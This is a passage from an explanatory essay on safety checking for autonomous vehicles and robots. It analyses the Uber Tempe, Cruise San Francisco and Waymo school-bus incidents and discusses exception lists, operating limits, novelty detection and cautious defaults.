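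Uber had made the software less cautious to avoid false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. If it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. The company then ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash. Entrepreneur reports that the new version detected the pedestrian 88 metres before impact, with four seconds to brake. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

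### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 had recognised her correctly before it lost track of her. A human-driven Nissan hit her in the next lane and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at about 19 miles per hour and stopped. The robotaxi then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) filed a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent with a California regulator. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Instead, the car pulled over because of two false facts:

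- *The collision was on the car's side.* Only the pedestrian's raised leg was visible to the relevant laser scanners, so the software put her beside the car instead of in front of it. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it responded to a side collision by pulling over.
- *The car was not yet in the outermost lane.* It was, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled incorrectly.

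These facts are consistent with each other, and if they had been true, pulling over might have been reasonable. But the car's sensors had also picked up several signs of what had really happened:

| Evidence | Time relative to the car moving again |
|---|---|
| The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane | 4.7 seconds before |
| The software recognises her as a pedestrian for the last time | 2.1 seconds before |
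| A front wheel runs over her, which triggers the anti-lock brakes | 1.6 seconds before |
| A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement | 2.0 seconds after |
| The left rear wheel's rotation no longer matches the others | 4.0 seconds after |

The mismatch between the wheels finally made the car stop.

A checker could have used the earlier evidence if its world model included the space under the car. The program that tracks a car hidden behind a bus uses similar reasoning. If a person disappears close to the robotaxi and nobody has seen her leave, she may be underneath it. The software should mark "somebody is under the car" as unknown, and a cautious check would block any movement until a camera or a person confirmed whether anyone was there.

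A simpler consistency check might have made things worse. The left-hand camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Qu and Veres suggest that if a single new fact contradicts an otherwise consistent world model, the robot may use its rules to correct that fact. Here, the software might have changed a true fact to fit a model that was otherwise wrong.

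A behaviour rule might also have helped before anyone was hurt, while the car's facts were still correct. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He argues that speeding up was inconsistent with California's rules on approaching people in crosswalks. A checker with the rule "do not speed up towards a person in a crosswalk" would have rejected the plan more than seven seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, while Koopman says braking as she entered its lane would have been enough. In either case, a slower car would have had a better chance of avoiding her.

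Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles and introduced an update that would have kept the car stationary after this collision. The company estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of driving that far without such a collision is between 61% and 95%, so a clean record would have been very weak evidence that the fault didn't exist.

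### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 incidents that school year in which a Waymo robotaxi illegally passed a school bus. In one, according to The Robot Report, the car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November, and it issued a recall in December.

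NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past without a crash while the bus's stop arms were still out.

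The car had stopped as the law required and asked for help, but the person gave it a false fact. A checker might have caught the mistake by comparing the answer with the camera images. If the cameras had detected an extended stop arm, contradicting the answer, the car could have kept waiting. The wording of the question makes this comparison harder because "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking separately whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on would have given the checker two facts to test.

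Four vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered, so a system like the one from Kimbrell and colleagues, which uses traffic to infer what the cameras have missed, might have wrongly treated the road as open.

The cause of the other incidents is less clear. A car that stops for a bus and then drives on may have stopped detecting the signals, or it may be treating the bus like a stop sign, where a short stop is enough. The rule for buses needs an "until", because the car must stay stopped until the signals end. A checker that used the stop-sign rule would approve the car's departure even if every fact it was given was correct.

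Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported in January that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, so human drivers break this rule too, but one morning is too little evidence to tell who breaks it more often.

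On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The lack of citations may reflect a real improvement, but an incident leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

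### Why the list of exceptions never ends

An engineer could respond to the Cruise crash by adding an exception, such as "after a collision, pull over unless somebody may be under the car". But the next crash may need a different exception. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*. An everyday rule depends on so many unstated conditions that no finite list of exceptions can cover them all.

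Even the school-bus rule has exceptions. A driver should move if a police officer waves the car on, or if the car has stopped on a railway crossing and a train is coming. An exception can have its own exceptions, such as when the "officer" is a teenager in a costume. Physical rules have exceptions too. "An unsupported object falls" isn't true of a helium balloon, and "a person can be in only one room at a time" isn't quite true of someone in a doorway.

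Changing the logic doesn't solve the problem of missing exceptions. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows after more facts are added, so a rule without the right exception produces the same conclusion whatever else the robot perceives. Defeasible logic allows an exception to cancel the conclusion, but somebody still has to write the exception. The robot also has to assume that no other exception applies, which is another form of the closed-world assumption.

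Each new exception also gives the robot another way to cancel a good rule by mistake. Suppose a rule has ten exceptions, and the robot wrongly detects each one in 1% of situations. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly cancels the rule is:

*1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%*

Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every common-sense constraint for a robot that does open-ended tasks. Their examples include not serving peanuts to someone allergic to them and not giving an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. People are also poor at judging which situations are worth listing. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when they discussed tracking a pedestrian through an impact, even though a similar impact had just happened in San Francisco.

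A rule with an incomplete list of exceptions can still be fairly safe if its default action does little harm. In situations the engineers forgot, "pull over unless..." makes a self-driving car move, while "stay still unless..." keeps it where it is. Neither list of exceptions will be complete, so engineers have to decide which mistake would do less harm.

### Keeping the robot where its rules work

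Engineers can restrict where and when the robot operates instead of writing rules for every situation. The permitted conditions are called its *operational design domain*. Uber's test vehicles could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 miles per hour, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow.

The Tempe crash happened within all of these limits, which restricted the car but couldn't stop people from crossing the road. Signs near the crash site already told pedestrians to use the crosswalk, yet a count three months later recorded 66 pedestrians in one day on a stretch of road without pavements. An event at a nearby business probably raised that number, but pedestrians were clearly part of the environment.

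Restrictions work better in a fenced factory cell, where the operator controls who and what can enter. Rules that excluded children, visitors, pets and moved furniture would exclude most homes, making a home robot much less useful. Software or a person also has to enforce the limits. Uber's software enforced the mapped route, but the human operator was responsible for stopping the test in bad weather.

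### Detecting the unfamiliar

A robot could also try to recognise when a situation is unlike anything in its training data, and then slow down or ask for help. Uber's software had a simple version of this, since it could label an object as unknown. But it then assumed that the object wouldn't move, so the label made the car less careful.

Unfamiliarity is harder to define for newer robots. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would mean for something to be unfamiliar to a model trained on data from the whole internet. Developers who build on such a model rarely have access to its training data. One established way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to compare the answers of several separately trained models, but this takes too much computation with models this large.

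A detector also has to distinguish unfamiliar things that affect safety from those that don't. Suppose a home robot encounters 200 objects a day, and two of them are unfamiliar in a way that affects safety. If a detector flags 95% of such objects and 5% of the rest, it will produce about two useful warnings and ten false alarms a day. Developers who expect too many false alarms may delay the robot's response, as Uber did with braking.

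### Waiting when in doubt

A cautious default makes the robot wait when it doesn't know enough. In San Francisco, this would have caused only a short delay. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within about five seconds of the collision, but it had already started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic.

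He also suggests that a company might choose a different default because a car that waits after every minor bump could delay an ambulance. Stranded robotaxis had already blocked streets in San Francisco, and the city had complained that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews.

A robot that is often uncertain may ask people for help too often, which Sinha and colleagues warn causes delays and defeats much of the purpose of a general-purpose robot. The person may also give the wrong answer, as the Waymo case shows.

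### Using a model with broader knowledge

A vision-language model may identify a blanket on a heater as a fire hazard even if no engineer has written that rule. Sinha and colleagues argue that a robot that can do almost anything may need a safety system with equally broad knowledge. They also want robots to remember relevant events. For example, a robot that has loosened a container's lid should remember that it can't safely pick the container up by the lid.

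But a safety system with such broad knowledge may be almost as hard to test as the robot itself. Even if it writes formulas for a logical checker, as RoboGuard from Ravichandran and colleagues does, the robot's safety still depends on whether those formulas are right and the map is complete.

In the bedroom, a broader model could supply the missing rule about cloth and heaters. But if that model also mistakes the heater for a bench, the rule won't apply, and the robot will still put the blanket on the heater.
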